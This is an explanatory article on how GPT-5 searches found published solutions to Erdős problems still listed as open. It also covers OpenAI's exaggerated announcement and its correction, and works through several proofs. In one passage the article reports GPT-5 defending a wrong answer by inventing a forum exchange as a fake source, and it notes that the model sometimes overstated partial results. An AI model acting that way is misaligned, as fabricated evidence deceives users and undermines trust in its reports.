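# How AI literature search found published solutions to Erdős problems still listed as open

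## The Erdős problems website and what "open" means on it

An Erdős problem is a question posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) and numbered on erdosproblems.com, a website run by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester. Bloom marks each problem as open or solved. In October 2025, mathematicians asked GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, about the open problems and learned that several already had published solutions, some of them decades old. Even a list carefully kept by a specialist could be decades out of date because of where the questions came from and what Bloom means by "open".

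### Erdős and his questions

Erdős worked chiefly in number theory and combinatorics, the study of finite structures such as graphs and families of sets. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, stayed with friends and sent problems to mathematicians around the world. His problems are scattered through more than 1,500 papers and a great many letters. Some appear in lists he compiled, and others are asides in papers about something else. Even the lists are hard to use. In their chapters on Erdős problems in Bubeck, Coester and colleagues' *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke point to a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham that poses many problems and has roughly 700 citations. Anyone who wants to know what became of one of those problems has,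 in principle, 700 papers to look through. An institute in Hungary had scanned many of Erdős's papers, but nobody had gathered the problems in one place before Bloom did.

Erdős offered prizes out of his own pocket for solutions to some of his problems. The sums ranged from $10 or $25 into the thousands and roughly indicate how hard or important he thought a problem was. He was not always consistent about the amount, so Bloom shows the highest on record. Only about a hundred of the problems on the site carry a prize.

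The problems vary widely in difficulty. One of the hardest was the unit distance problem of 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It led to numerous papers and partial results before an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's conjecture in May 2026. Other problems had received hardly any attention. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI systems have solved were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Specialists would almost certainly have noticed a published solution to the unit distance problem because they were all watching for one, but a solution to a forgotten problem can appear in print without anyone connecting the two.

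### How Bloom built the list

Bloom began collecting problems for his own use in early 2023. He found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved and which had been forgotten. He put the list online so he could reach it from anywhere, expecting, as he told Quanta Magazine, "that maybe nobody would use it". ChatGPT wrote the code for the first version, which held a couple of hundred problems. Boris Alexeev dates the launch to around May 2023 in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, while Sawhney and Sellke date it to early 2024.

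Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the more obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Finding an old solution in a forgotten journal serves that purpose as well as a new proof does.

Bloom says in the site's list of frequently asked questions that he wants to include all of the interesting problems, by his own subjective standard, rather than everything Erdős asked. A question qualifies if Erdős put it in a standalone problem list or offered money for it, but a remark at the end of a long technical lemma asking whether the bound can be improved usually does not. Bloom also rewrites many of the statements because he often found Erdős's wording hard to follow or needlessly long, and where Erdős was ambiguous, he has had to decide which version makes the most sense. A paper that answers the original question may therefore share very little wording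 with the version on the site.

By the end of August 2025 the list had grown to nearly a thousand problems, about a third of them solved, according to *A crowdsourced project to link up erdosproblems.com to the OEIS*. That announcement describes a plan by Bloom and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, to connect the problems with an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Two months later Sawhney and Sellke counted 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. Because Bloom keeps adding problems, the number of open ones can stay the same or rise even as people solve them.

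In the same August some colleagues suggested that Bloom let visitors comment, and he added a discussion thread to each problem, again with code from ChatGPT. Until then people had mainly consulted the site. Now a reader who knew of a reference or had part of a proof could post it under the problem. Most threads drew only an occasional remark, but some became collaborations between strangers. In early November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade before, posted progress on problem #1102. Later that day Tao claimed to have found a flaw, and van Doorn convinced him otherwise.

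The new activity also showed how easily people could overlook an existing solution. Shortly after the forum opened, Tao solved problem #987 and wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Alexeev reports that Tao did not know Erdős had already solved the problem.

### What "open" records

Each problem has a short status label and a colour, green for solved and red for open. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Huschenbeth (2026) asked which labels should count as open, and Bloom explained how he assigns them. The label now comes from a public database that Tao started and other people can edit, while Bloom sets the colour by hand. The two usually agree because someone updates the database at about the time Bloom changes the site.

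The site uses more than two labels. A problem can be "falsifiable", which means that a finite counterexample would refute it, or "verifiable", which means that a finite example would prove it, and Bloom colours both red. A few are "decidable", which means that only a finite computation remains. Huschenbeth noticed that Bloom had also coloured one of these, #580, red, and guessed that the computation was too large to carry out. Bloom described the label as a summary of the fuller account on the problem's page, and said it was sometimes somewhat arbitrary. He wrote that for many problems it is a matter of taste when they count as solved, for instance when someone has proved the claim for all large integers and only a finite check is left.

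The status of these borderline cases is less uncertain than that of problems whose label looks clear. Beneath each open problem, Bloom prints a disclaimer that the status reflects his current belief, that there may be literature he is unaware of, and that readers should search for themselves before putting serious work into a solution. He answers the question of whether the database is up to date with "No, but that is the eventual goal," and advises readers not to assume that a problem listed as unsolved is in fact unsolved.

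Sawhney and Sellke say more bluntly that "open" means, roughly, that "at least 1 professional mathematician" has searched online for a published solution and not found one. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) quote the same sentence as a warning to readers of their Google DeepMind study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. When that study came up in Huschenbeth's thread, the Lean contributor Yaël Dillies remarked that it was a long way of saying that "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published".

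Under the site's definition, a problem can be listed as open even if the person who searched for a solution was not a specialist in the right field and spent no more than an evening looking. Anyone can check a "solved" label by looking up the proof it rests on. An "open" label means that nobody has come across a proof, so its reliability depends on how hard people have looked, which for the unit distance problem they had done for decades.

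### Problem #490

As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on the question that is now #490 and described it to other students at an informal meeting as a beautiful problem. He eventually came across a 1976 paper that had settled it.

The problem is how large two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N can be if all the products ab, with a from A and b from B, are different. Since no product is greater than N², the number of pairs, |A|·|B|, cannot exceed N². Erdős conjectured that the limit is smaller by a factor of log N, meaning that for some constant C, |A|·|B| is always at most C·N²/log N.

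An example in the site's entry, *Problem #490*, shows that no bound of a smaller order could hold. Let A be the set of whole numbers up to N/2, and let B be the set of primes between N/2 and N. If two products ap and a′p′ were equal for different primes p and p′, p would divide a′. This is impossible because a′ is at most N/2 and p is larger than that, so all the products are distinct. For N = 20, the sets are {1, …, 10} and {11, 13, 17, 19}, which give 40 different products. For large N, there are about N/(2 log N) primes between N/2 and N, so |A|·|B| is about N²/(4 log N), which has the order Erdős predicted.

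By 1976 the solution had been reported in print three times, twice under Erdős's own name, yet a capable student who liked the problem could still miss it. In his 1972 survey *Extremal Problems in Number Theory*, Erdős recalled that he had made the conjecture nearly forty years earlier and reported that Endre Szemerédi had just found a "surprisingly simple proof", which would appear in the *Journal of Number Theory*. Szemerédi's paper came out in 1976, as did a joint paper, Erdös and Szemerédi (1976), which according to its abstract also contains a simple proof of the theorem. The title of Szemerédi's own paper, "On a problem of P. Erdős", reveals neither the subject nor the result, which cannot have made the proof easier to find.

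Even here, "solved" covers only part of what Erdős asked. In the survey he also asked whether the largest possible value of |A|·|B|, divided by N²/log N, tends to a limit as N grows and, if so, what it is. He was not sure that the limit exists, and he called finding the exact maximum "almost certainly hopeless". The example with primes gives a ratio of about 1/4. The site's entry credits van Doorn with observing, in a comment on another problem, that the limit must be at least 1 if it exists.

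Sawhney's experience was not unusual. He and Sellke write that mathematicians have spent a fair amount of futile effort on problems that turned out to have known solutions. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on the site went from open to solved during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or between five and six a month. Some of these had been solved years earlier, and their status changed because someone rediscovered or verified the solution. Quanta does not say how many, so the figure does not measure how often lost papers were found. But people were already using ordinary means to rediscover or verify old solutions and mark the problems as solved before the searches of October 2025.

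### Searching with a statement instead of keywords

Searching the literature by ordinary means was slow. A mathematician who suspects that a result exists either follows references from paper to paper or tries to guess the phrase its author would have used. Sawhney took the second approach, using Google. In Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he recalls that some Erdős problems looked too approachable to still be open, and that with enough searching he would find a reference.

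Keyword search works badly for mathematics because it matches words, and the same problem can be written in different notation. Bloom states #490 in terms of sets A and B inside {1, …, N}, with a bound on |A|·|B|. Erdős's survey uses two sequences, a₁ < … < aₖ and b₁ < … < bₗ, with a bound on the product kl. The problem is the same, but the two versions share almost no symbols. Searching for the number 490 doesn't help either, because Bloom assigned it decades after the papers appeared.

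A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to write replies to prompts. The user gives a model with web access the statement of a problem, or a screenshot of it, and asks whether anyone has answered it. The model words the question in several ways, sends each version to a search engine, opens the papers that come back and compares their theorems with the problem. It can also follow references from one paper to the next and read German. Comparing theorems is its greatest advantage over a search engine, because a paper may settle a question without stating it. One of the October finds rested on a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem and proves a more general result in different vocabulary. A reader has to notice that the problem is a special case of that result.

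Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that it is a mistake to call such a model "just a search engine", since once or twice it had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. The same ability can also produce errors that a list of search results does not, because the model returns a claim that a particular theorem answers the question. Someone still has to check the paper, because that claim can be wrong even when the paper is real. The theorem may need an extra hypothesis or use a familiar term in a narrower sense.

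## October 2025: GPT-5 searches the list and OpenAI corrects its announcement

By late September 2025, some visitors to erdosproblems.com were asking language models for references on the problems. They found published solutions to #1008 and #737 this way, and Sawhney and Sellke cite both discussion threads in Bubeck and colleagues' paper as efforts like their own. A third find, on 11 October, prompted Sawhney and Sellke to search the whole list. It was for #339, a question about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct members of a fixed set.

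Sawhney came across #339 on an idle evening in October, according to Scientific American, and thought it looked too straightforward to still be open. He had recently begun using ChatGPT instead of Google to check the literature, so he gave it a screenshot of the problem's page. GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that spends longer on each question, found the solution in its first reply. People on the site's forum had discussed #339 earlier without finding the solution.

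Sawhney then contacted Sellke, who had recently taken leave from an academic post to work at OpenAI. Within a week they had asked GPT-5 about every open problem on the site.

### How the search worked

When Sawhney had browsed the site by himself, he stopped at problems that looked approachable. He and Sellke now went through all of the nearly 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. For each one, they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it and told the model to search the internet for a solution or, if it found none, to report any partial progress significant enough to mention on the site.

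The mathematicians used prompts that contained nothing specific to any one problem, so they could not steer the model, even by accident, towards a field or author they already suspected. They also needed no expertise in the many areas the list covers until the model returned a paper to check.

The prompt told the model to keep searching even if a problem was labeled "open". Sawhney and Sellke do not explain why, but the label is on the page the model receives, and the model might otherwise just repeat it. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, had a related difficulty when they tried to get new proofs from a later model, GPT-5.2. They told Quanta Magazine that it made little progress if they told it nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were.

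To get through the whole list, Sawhney and Sellke used ChatGPT along with OpenAI's programming interface, which lets a script send queries automatically, and some of the company's internal tools. The interface and internal tools let them run many searches in parallel. Sellke put the total at thousands of queries, which works out to three or more per problem on average. Repeating a search can help because the model may try different phrases and open different papers the second time.

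GPT-5 also filtered the thousands of replies, which were too many for two people to read closely. Sawhney and Sellke then checked references by hand. Most were easy to verify, but a few took more work. The main argument behind #1043 was in German, so GPT-5 translated and explained it so that they could go through the proof themselves. For #515, they had to make sure that a 1984 paper used a technical term in a broad enough sense, and GPT-5 pointed them to the passages that clarified its meaning. Although GPT-5 was helping to check its own finds, the two mathematicians could verify its claims against the printed text.

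Sawhney and Sellke believe the automation saved them time without changing what they could find. They expect that someone using the ordinary ChatGPT interface would have got similar results on any one problem. Sawhney made the find that started the project with one screenshot, which supports their view. Reproducing the whole search would be harder, because outsiders do not have OpenAI's internal tools. Bubeck and colleagues also warn in their introduction that GPT-5's results can depend on fine details of the prompt and the follow-up questions.

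### What the search returned

Bubeck and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2025:

| Outcome | Number | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solution in an earlier publication | 10 | 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883 (second of two parts), 903, 1043, 1079 |
| Noteworthy partial result in an earlier publication | 10 | 32, 167, 188, 750, 788, 811, 827, 829, 1011, 1017 |
| Misprint in the website's statement | 1 | 1041 |

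Sellke's original October announcement counted #1041 as an eleventh partial result. Correcting a misprint is useful but isn't progress on the problem, and the November paper lists #1041 separately. Scientific American still used the older figure in early 2026, reporting "partial solutions to 11 more."

In a week's work, searches with GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of the nearly 700 open problems, or about one in seventy. Until then, Bloom and the site's users had been marking five or six problems a month as solved.

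GPT-5 also turned up partial results. For #827, it found work in which Martínez and Roldán-Pensado identify an error in Erdős's original paper and repair the argument. For #750, it found a theorem about a slightly different question and supplied the short step needed to derive a result about Erdős's question. Neither finding fully solves the problem, but anyone starting on these problems would want to know about them.

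GPT-5 also produced a new idea for #848, rather than finding a published solution. Sawhney and Sellke used it, together with earlier forum suggestions by van Doorn, Weisenberg and Cambie, to settle the problem. They do not include this result in the ten, and present the proof in a separate chapter on new results.

### Invented references, false leads and missed solutions

Language models have a reputation for inventing references, but Sawhney and Sellke report that GPT-5's were generally accurate. They never caught it presenting a paper as a solution when the paper was not one, but it sometimes made too much of a partial result. Models are likely to make this kind of error because deciding whether a related theorem is worth mentioning is more a matter of taste than deciding whether a theorem answers the question.

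Sawhney and Sellke's finding applies only to the replies they saw. GPT-5 had already filtered the results of the automated searches, and it may have removed some invented papers before they could see them. This hardly matters for judging whether the method works, because the filter is part of the method, but it makes the finding weaker evidence about what GPT-5 produces before filtering.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another contributor to the paper, writes that GPT-5 rarely invents references, and that even the invented ones can lead to useful real papers. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who also contributed, asked it a question about error-correcting codes. GPT-5 defended a wrong answer by inventing an internet forum exchange in which one of them had asked the same question and received that answer. False claims are much easier to catch when the request is for a document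 that can be opened, as Sawhney and Sellke's was, than when it is for the solution to a mathematical problem.

A filter, whether a hurried reader or another run of the model, can also discard good leads. The paper describes one that would have been easy to dismiss. In August 2025 Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, asked GPT-5 for work related to his theorem about covering convex sets. The model suggested a well-known paper on optimization with several competing goals. That paper seemed unrelated to the theorem at first, and Zhivotovskiy remarks that one could have mistaken the suggestion for a hallucination, something the model had made up. He worked through the proof and found that it gave a closely related result.

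Sawhney and Sellke do not say how many replies the filter rejected, how many promising leads they followed up and dropped, how long the checking took or what the queries cost, so readers cannot work out how much effort went into each solution. Sellke worked for OpenAI, and Sawhney had taken leave from Columbia University to join the company by early 2026, so both had some interest in the method looking good. That hardly affects the ten solutions, which any mathematician can look up, but outsiders can learn about the failures only if the people who ran the search report them.

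They also do not estimate how many published solutions GPT-5 missed. They could have shown the model only the statements of the 420 or so problems already marked as solved and counted how often it found the known solution, but they describe no such test. GPT-5 certainly missed some. Feng and colleagues report that when Google DeepMind ran its own system over the open problems in December, it found existing solutions to #333, #591 and #705, among others. These numbers are low enough that the problems were almost certainly on the list when GPT-5 searched it in October. The October search therefore showed that at least ten of the problems listed as open had published solutions, but not how many did in total.

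### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

OpenAI's researchers announced the finds on X in several posts over about a week. Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote the first after the success with #339. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), he posted on 12 October that "GPT-5-pro is superhuman at literature search". (Bubeck later gave the date as 11 October, possibly because of time zones.) He added that the model had "solved" #339, in quotation marks, by realizing that somebody had solved it 20 years before, so the full post made clear that the proof was not new.

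Sellke posted the results for the full list on Friday 17 October. He wrote that they had used thousands of queries to find solutions to ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", and he gave the problems' numbers. He also wrote that GPT-5 had found significant partial progress on eleven others, which they had added to the website. An earlier message in the thread had made it clearer that this was a literature search, but anyone who read only Sellke's post had to know what "listed as open" means on Bloom's site to understand that. Bubeck also promoted the results that Friday, in a post that about 100,000 people viewed.

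Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that the model had "made progress on 11 others" and that all the problems had been "open for decades".

Weil had described problems as unsolved when they were only listed as open on the website. The website still listed #1043 as open in 2025, although its solution was published in 1961. Erdős and two co-authors had posed the problem in 1958, so it was open for about three years. The second half of the post was also wrong, because mathematicians had made the progress on the other problems in papers that GPT-5 found. eWeek made a similar mistake when it reported that GPT-5 had "made" the partial progress.

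Bloom, the site's owner, replied to Weil and called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He wrote that GPT-5 had found papers with solutions that he "personally was unaware of", and he explained what "open" means on his site. The Decoder, a news site about AI, quoted him as saying "misinterpretation", which would imply a misunderstanding, but eWeek gives the fuller text.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on "hoisted by their own petard", an old phrase for people blown up by their own bomb. Both men worked for competitors of OpenAI and had reason to welcome its mistake, but they were right that the claim was false.

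Bubeck deleted his 17 October post the next day and said that people had misunderstood him. Weil's post also disappeared, but The Decoder preserved it in a screenshot. The Decoder reports that most of the original posts were deleted and that the researchers admitted their mistake.

### The argument over "found solutions"

Much of the dispute was about the word "found". Finding a solution to an open problem normally means working it out, but it can also mean locating one in the literature. Sellke's post can be read either way, and the OpenAI researchers had some reason to think people would take the second meaning. Bubeck had announced #339 as a feat of literature search less than a week earlier, the thread Sellke was adding to mentioned literature search, and Sellke had been careful to write "listed as open", so someone who had followed the story from the beginning would have known what he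 meant.

In *Erdosgate*, a post on his newsletter, Gary Marcus wrote that readers had imagined GPT-5 producing original solutions to open problems when, to oversimplify slightly, it had crawled the web for answers to problems already solved. Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, was unconvinced by Bubeck's claim that people had misunderstood him. The episode reminded Marcus of 2019, when OpenAI announced that a robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube. He had looked into that claim and found the word "solved" misleading, and he says the company refused to correct it.

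Readers could reasonably think that GPT-5 might have proved something new. In August Bubeck had given GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on optimization, and the model had proved a stronger theorem than the one in the paper, though still short of the best possible result. The idea for #848 also came from GPT-5. By the autumn of 2025 a language model could contribute to a modest new proof, so readers who saw the words "found solutions" could not dismiss new proofs as far-fetched. The Decoder criticizes Bubeck for choosing the ambiguous phrase even though he knew exactly what GPT-5 had contributed.

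This defence does not work for Weil's post, because he called the problems "previously unsolved", not previously marked as unsolved. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, one commenter still argued that the announcement was unclear but "far from incorrect", since GPT-5 had found solutions and the problems had been marked unsolved. Another replied that no reading of "previously unsolved" could make the post true if the solutions already existed. The second commenter guessed that Weil had misunderstood Sellke's "listed as open" rather than set out to deceive anyone, but said he should have double-checked such a big claim before posting it. Misunderstanding is the more plausible explanation, because Sellke had published the problem numbers and anyone could look them up on Bloom's site, so a deliberate falsehood would have been easy to expose.

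Some of the criticism went too far. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". GPT-5 had named the papers that contained the solutions, which is how Sawhney and Sellke were able to check them. Weil, not GPT-5, left out the original authors. Marcus quotes a friend who compared the announcement to telling your girlfriend that you have "figured out" a problem when you have just googled it. The joke is fair about the wording, but it makes the search sound easier than it was, since Bloom maintains the list and had not known of these papers.

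The following week, Bubeck wrote a long post, which Marcus quotes in an update. He accepted that his earlier posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and went through one example in detail to show why he had been excited. He wrote that the point was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own" but about helping researchers navigate existing knowledge. He said his remark about a problem solved 20 years ago had been "tongue-in-cheek" and that he now thought the moment called for a more serious tone. The post clarifies what GPT-5 had done, but in the passages Marcus quotes, Bubeck defends his October 11 post, which was accurate, and not the wording of the one he deleted.

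The formal correction came in the paper of 20 November, which has Bubeck, Sellke and Weil among its authors. It describes the achievement as "Locating previously published solutions to 10 problems not previously marked as known", which rules out Weil's reading.

Later accounts repeated both versions of the story. In January 2026, Feng and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 identified ten problems already resolved in the literature. They work at the company whose chief executive had called the affair embarrassing, and they do not mention the quarrel. The New York Times article *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* traces the excitement about GPT-5's mathematical ability to Weil's post, which it summarizes as saying that the technology had answered several Erdős problems.

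### Tao on the uses of AI in mathematics

At the time, Terence Tao was recommending that mathematicians use AI for much the same kind of work that GPT-5 had done. According to The Decoder, he thought its most immediate promise was in speeding up tedious tasks such as literature searches, rather than in solving the hardest open problems, where he saw only "isolated examples of progress". eWeek's summary of his position also lists finding patterns and generating hypotheses among the routine tasks. He believed that AI could help to "industrialize" mathematics, provided that human experts reviewed and classified its output before anyone relied on it.

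The search of Bloom's list fitted this description. It meant repeating the same dull task several hundred times, which no mathematician would willingly have done, and a wrong answer took little time to reject once someone opened the paper. Afterwards, people had to confirm that the theorems applied and, as the following days showed, describe the results correctly. Tao's view of the hardest problems was a judgement about the systems of that autumn, and it was soon out of date, as an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture seven months later.

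Interest in the website rose sharply after the October announcement, according to Feng and colleagues, and more people began trying AI tools on the problems. Tao started a public page, the AI contributions wiki, to track what the tools had done. It lists proofs and literature searches separately.

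## Four of the October finds worked through

In Bubeck and colleagues' paper, Sawhney and Sellke describe four of their finds in detail: the solutions to #339, #515 and #1043, and a partial result for #750. They call these cases representative, but they picked #515, #750 and #1043 to illustrate how hard the mathematical literature is to search, so some of the other finds were probably easier.

### #339: sums of distinct numbers

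A set A of whole numbers is a basis of order r if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most r members of A, and r is the smallest number for which this is true. Members may repeat in a sum. Erdős and Graham (1980), in *On bases with an exact order*, mention the positive odd numbers. These form a basis of order 2, because every odd number is a member and every even number is a sum of two odd ones, such as 8 = 1 + 7.

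Problem #339 asks what is left if each sum must have exactly r terms, all of them different. Mathematicians write r×A for the set of numbers with such a sum. When A is the set of odd numbers, 2×A consists of the even numbers from 4 upwards. The number 2 is missing because its only sum is 1 + 1, and all the odd numbers are missing because two odd numbers never add up to one. So r×A need not contain every large number, and the question is whether it must at least have positive lower density. To find the lower density of a set, count its members up to x, divide by x, and take the lower limit as x grows:

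lower density of B = lim inf |B ∩ {1, …, x}| / x

The even numbers have lower density 1/2, while the squares have lower density 0 because there are only about √x of them up to x. A set with positive lower density contains at least some fixed fraction of the numbers up to x, for all large enough x.

If every large number is a sum of exactly two members of A, then every large odd number is a sum of two different members, because a + a is even. So 2×A contains every large odd number and has lower density at least 1/2. This argument fails for three terms, because a + a + b can be odd.

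Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne (2003), in *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*, proved that the answer is yes for every r. Their abstract repeats two conjectures from Erdős and Graham's long survey, one of which is #339. Anyone checking the reference must also confirm that "basis" means the same thing in the paper and in Bloom's statement, because a theorem about sums of exactly r members would cover fewer sets than Bloom's "at most r". *Answer to a question by Burr and Erdős on restricted addition*, by the same three mathematicians, defines a basis with "at most" and restates their earlier theorem in those terms.

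That later paper also explains why the result Erdős and Graham asked for could not be made much stronger. Stefan Burr and Erdős had wondered whether the gaps between sums of distinct members must stay bounded. If so, that would have given another proof of #339. Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne found that from order 3 onwards the gaps can grow without limit. Their construction for order 3 gives a set that starts with 0, the numbers from 3 to 12, 21, and then 54. Three members can make every number from 45 to 53 if 21 is used twice (21 + 21 + 3 up to 21 + 21 + 11), but the largest sum below 54 without repetition is 21 + 12 + 11 = 44, so all nine of those numbers are missing. The pattern then repeats on a larger scale, and the next gap is 2,916 numbers long. Even so, just before each new block the missing numbers make up only about a fifth of all the numbers so far, so the density stays positive,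 as the 2003 theorem requires.

This solution was the least hidden of the four. The paper's title names Erdős, and its abstract restates the conjecture in nearly the same terms as the website. But the paper is one of hundreds that cite the survey, and it has just eight citations in Scopus. Its title also calls the subject "restricted addition", a phrase that does not appear in Bloom's statement of the problem. A specialist who knew the phrase could have found the paper with an ordinary search engine, but GPT-5 Pro found it from Sawhney's screenshot alone.

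### #515: an integral along a path to infinity

An entire function is a function of a complex variable that equals a single power series on the whole plane. Polynomials are entire, and so are e^z and sin z. Erdős included #515 in *Some unsolved problems* (1961), a list that ranges from number theory and set theory to geometry and analysis. Let f be an entire function that is not a polynomial. Is there a path γ running to infinity on which

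∫ |f(z)|^(−λ) |dz|

is finite for every λ > 0? The symbol |dz| means that the integral adds up |f|^(−λ) by length along the path. For the integral to be finite, |f| has to grow quickly as the path runs outwards.

For f(z) = e^z, the positive real axis works because |f| = e^x there, and the integral from 0 to infinity is 1/λ. The imaginary axis does not work because |f| = 1 along its entire infinite length, so the integral is infinite. Erdős had to exclude polynomials because they grow too slowly. For example, when f(z) = z, the integral is infinite whenever λ is 1 or less.

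Alfred Huber had come close in 1957 by proving that for each λ there is a path on which the integral is finite. His theorem allows a different path for each λ, whereas Erdős wanted one path that works for all of them. A reader or an AI model that overlooks this difference could easily mistake Huber's theorem for the answer.

GPT-5 instead returned a 1984 paper by Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman, *On the growth of subharmonic functions along paths*. A function u on the plane is subharmonic if its value at any point is no larger than its average over a circle around that point. (Sawhney and Sellke print this inequality the wrong way round, but their deduction does not depend on the slip.) Write M(r) for the largest value of u on the circle |z| = r. Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman proved that if M(r)/log r tends to infinity, there is a single path to infinity on which

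∫ e^(−λu) |dz|

is finite for every λ > 0.

To apply this theorem to Erdős's question, take u = log|f|. Then e^(−λu) = |f|^(−λ), so the two integrals agree. The function log|f| satisfies both of the theorem's conditions. It is subharmonic because f is entire, which is a classical result. For the growth condition, suppose that M(r)/log r did not tend to infinity. Then for some N, |f| would be at most r^N on arbitrarily large circles of radius r. Cauchy's estimate, a standard bound on the coefficients of a power series, would then bound the size of the coefficient of z^k by r^(N−k). For k > N this bound tends to 0 as r grows, so all those coefficients are 0 and f is a polynomial, contrary to assumption.

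Sawhney and Sellke also had to check what Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman meant by "subharmonic". Some textbooks require subharmonic functions to be continuous and finite, but log|f| is minus infinity wherever f is zero. Under that stricter definition, the theorem would cover only functions without zeros, such as e^z, and would leave most of #515 open. The paper leaves little doubt that its definition is broader. Lewis and colleagues remark that u may not be continuous, and they name u = log|f| as a special case that Zhang Guanghou had proved in 1977 for entire functions of finite order, which are those that grow no faster than e^(|z|^k) for some k. These include sin z, which is zero at every multiple of π, so the definition has to allow the value minus infinity.

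The path avoids the zeros, so they cause no trouble in the proof. Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman start at a point where u is positive and build the path in pieces. By the end of each piece, u has grown by at least a fixed factor, and it never drops below a fixed fraction of its value at the start of the piece. The pieces also get longer, but the growth condition limits how fast. If a piece starts where u has the value U, then for any ε > 0 its length is eventually less than e^(εU). For any λ, the factor e^(−λu) therefore shrinks faster than the pieces lengthen, and the total is finite. The same path works for every λ because λ comes in only after they have built the path.

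Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman present their theorem as the solution to a problem from a 1967 collection by Walter Hayman, not to one of Erdős's, so a reader following citations of Erdős's list would have had no reason to open their paper. A keyword search would not have helped much either, because the most distinctive part of #515 is a formula. GPT-5 later found a second source, a 256-page survey that mentions the connection with Erdős's problem on page 27. Sawhney and Sellke write that the connection is not the focus of the 1984 paper. That is fair, but the paper gives the special case u = log|f| on its second page, so a reader would not have had to think of the substitution.

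### #750: graphs that look almost bipartite

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. If no finite number is enough, the chromatic number is infinite. A set of vertices is independent if no edge joins two of them, and a graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two independent sets.

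In a bipartite graph with m vertices, one side has at least m/2 vertices and forms an independent set. Erdős asked how nearly this can hold in a graph that is very far from bipartite. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 750* states the full question in Lean: given any function f(m) that tends to infinity, however slowly, is there a graph of infinite chromatic number in which every m vertices include an independent set of size at least m/2 − f(m)? The shortfall f(m) has to grow because Jon Folkman had earlier proved that if it never exceeds a fixed number k, the chromatic number is at most 2k + 2.

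GPT-5 found a theorem by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi (1982), in *On almost bipartite large chromatic graphs*. For every ε > 0, they constructed a graph of infinite chromatic number in which any m vertices include at least (1 − ε)m that form a bipartite graph. The theorem is about bipartite pieces, whereas #750 asks for independent sets, but only a short step separates them. Split the bipartite piece into its two sides. The larger side is independent and has at least

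(1 − ε)m/2 = m/2 − εm/2

vertices. If ε is 0.1, for example, any 100 vertices include 90 that form a bipartite graph, and at least 45 of those are independent. This settles Erdős's question when f(m) is a fixed fraction of m, however small. It does not settle it for slower functions such as √m or log m. Erdős and colleagues noted that ε could shrink to 0 as m grows, but they did not know how fast.

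Their construction starts with a fixed whole number k. The vertices of the graph are all the sets of k whole numbers, and an edge joins two sets if one turns into the other by losing its smallest element and gaining a new largest one. With k = 4, for instance, an edge joins {1, 4, 7, 9} to {4, 7, 9, 12}. The chromatic number is infinite because, by Ramsey's theorem, any colouring of the sets with finitely many colours leaves some k + 1 numbers whose k-element subsets all have the same colour. An edge joins the subset without the largest of these numbers to the subset without the smallest, so two joined sets have the same colour.

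Take any m of the vertices. In each set, k − 2 of the k elements lie strictly between the smallest and the largest. By averaging, some number x is such an inner element in at least a fraction 1 − 2/k of the chosen sets that contain it. Keep those sets and discard the other chosen sets that contain x. Moving along an edge shifts x by one place, for example from third to second, so no edge joins two kept sets that both have x in an even place, or two that both have x in an odd place. No edge joins a kept set to a chosen set without x, because moving along an edge removes only the smallest or largest element. Repeating the procedure on the remaining sets and combining the results therefore gives one bipartite graph with at least (1 − 2/k)m of the original vertices, and a large enough k makes 2/k smaller than ε.

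The step from bipartite pieces to independent sets is in the 1982 paper. A few lines before the theorem, Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi write that the guaranteed size of an independent set is "clearly" at least half that of a bipartite piece. Sawhney and Sellke report that GPT-5 took this step without prompting and that, to their knowledge, it came from the model's own reasoning. They add that an ordinary web search could not have supplied it. GPT-5 may have worked the step out itself, since it is easy, but it would also have found it in the paper if it read closely.

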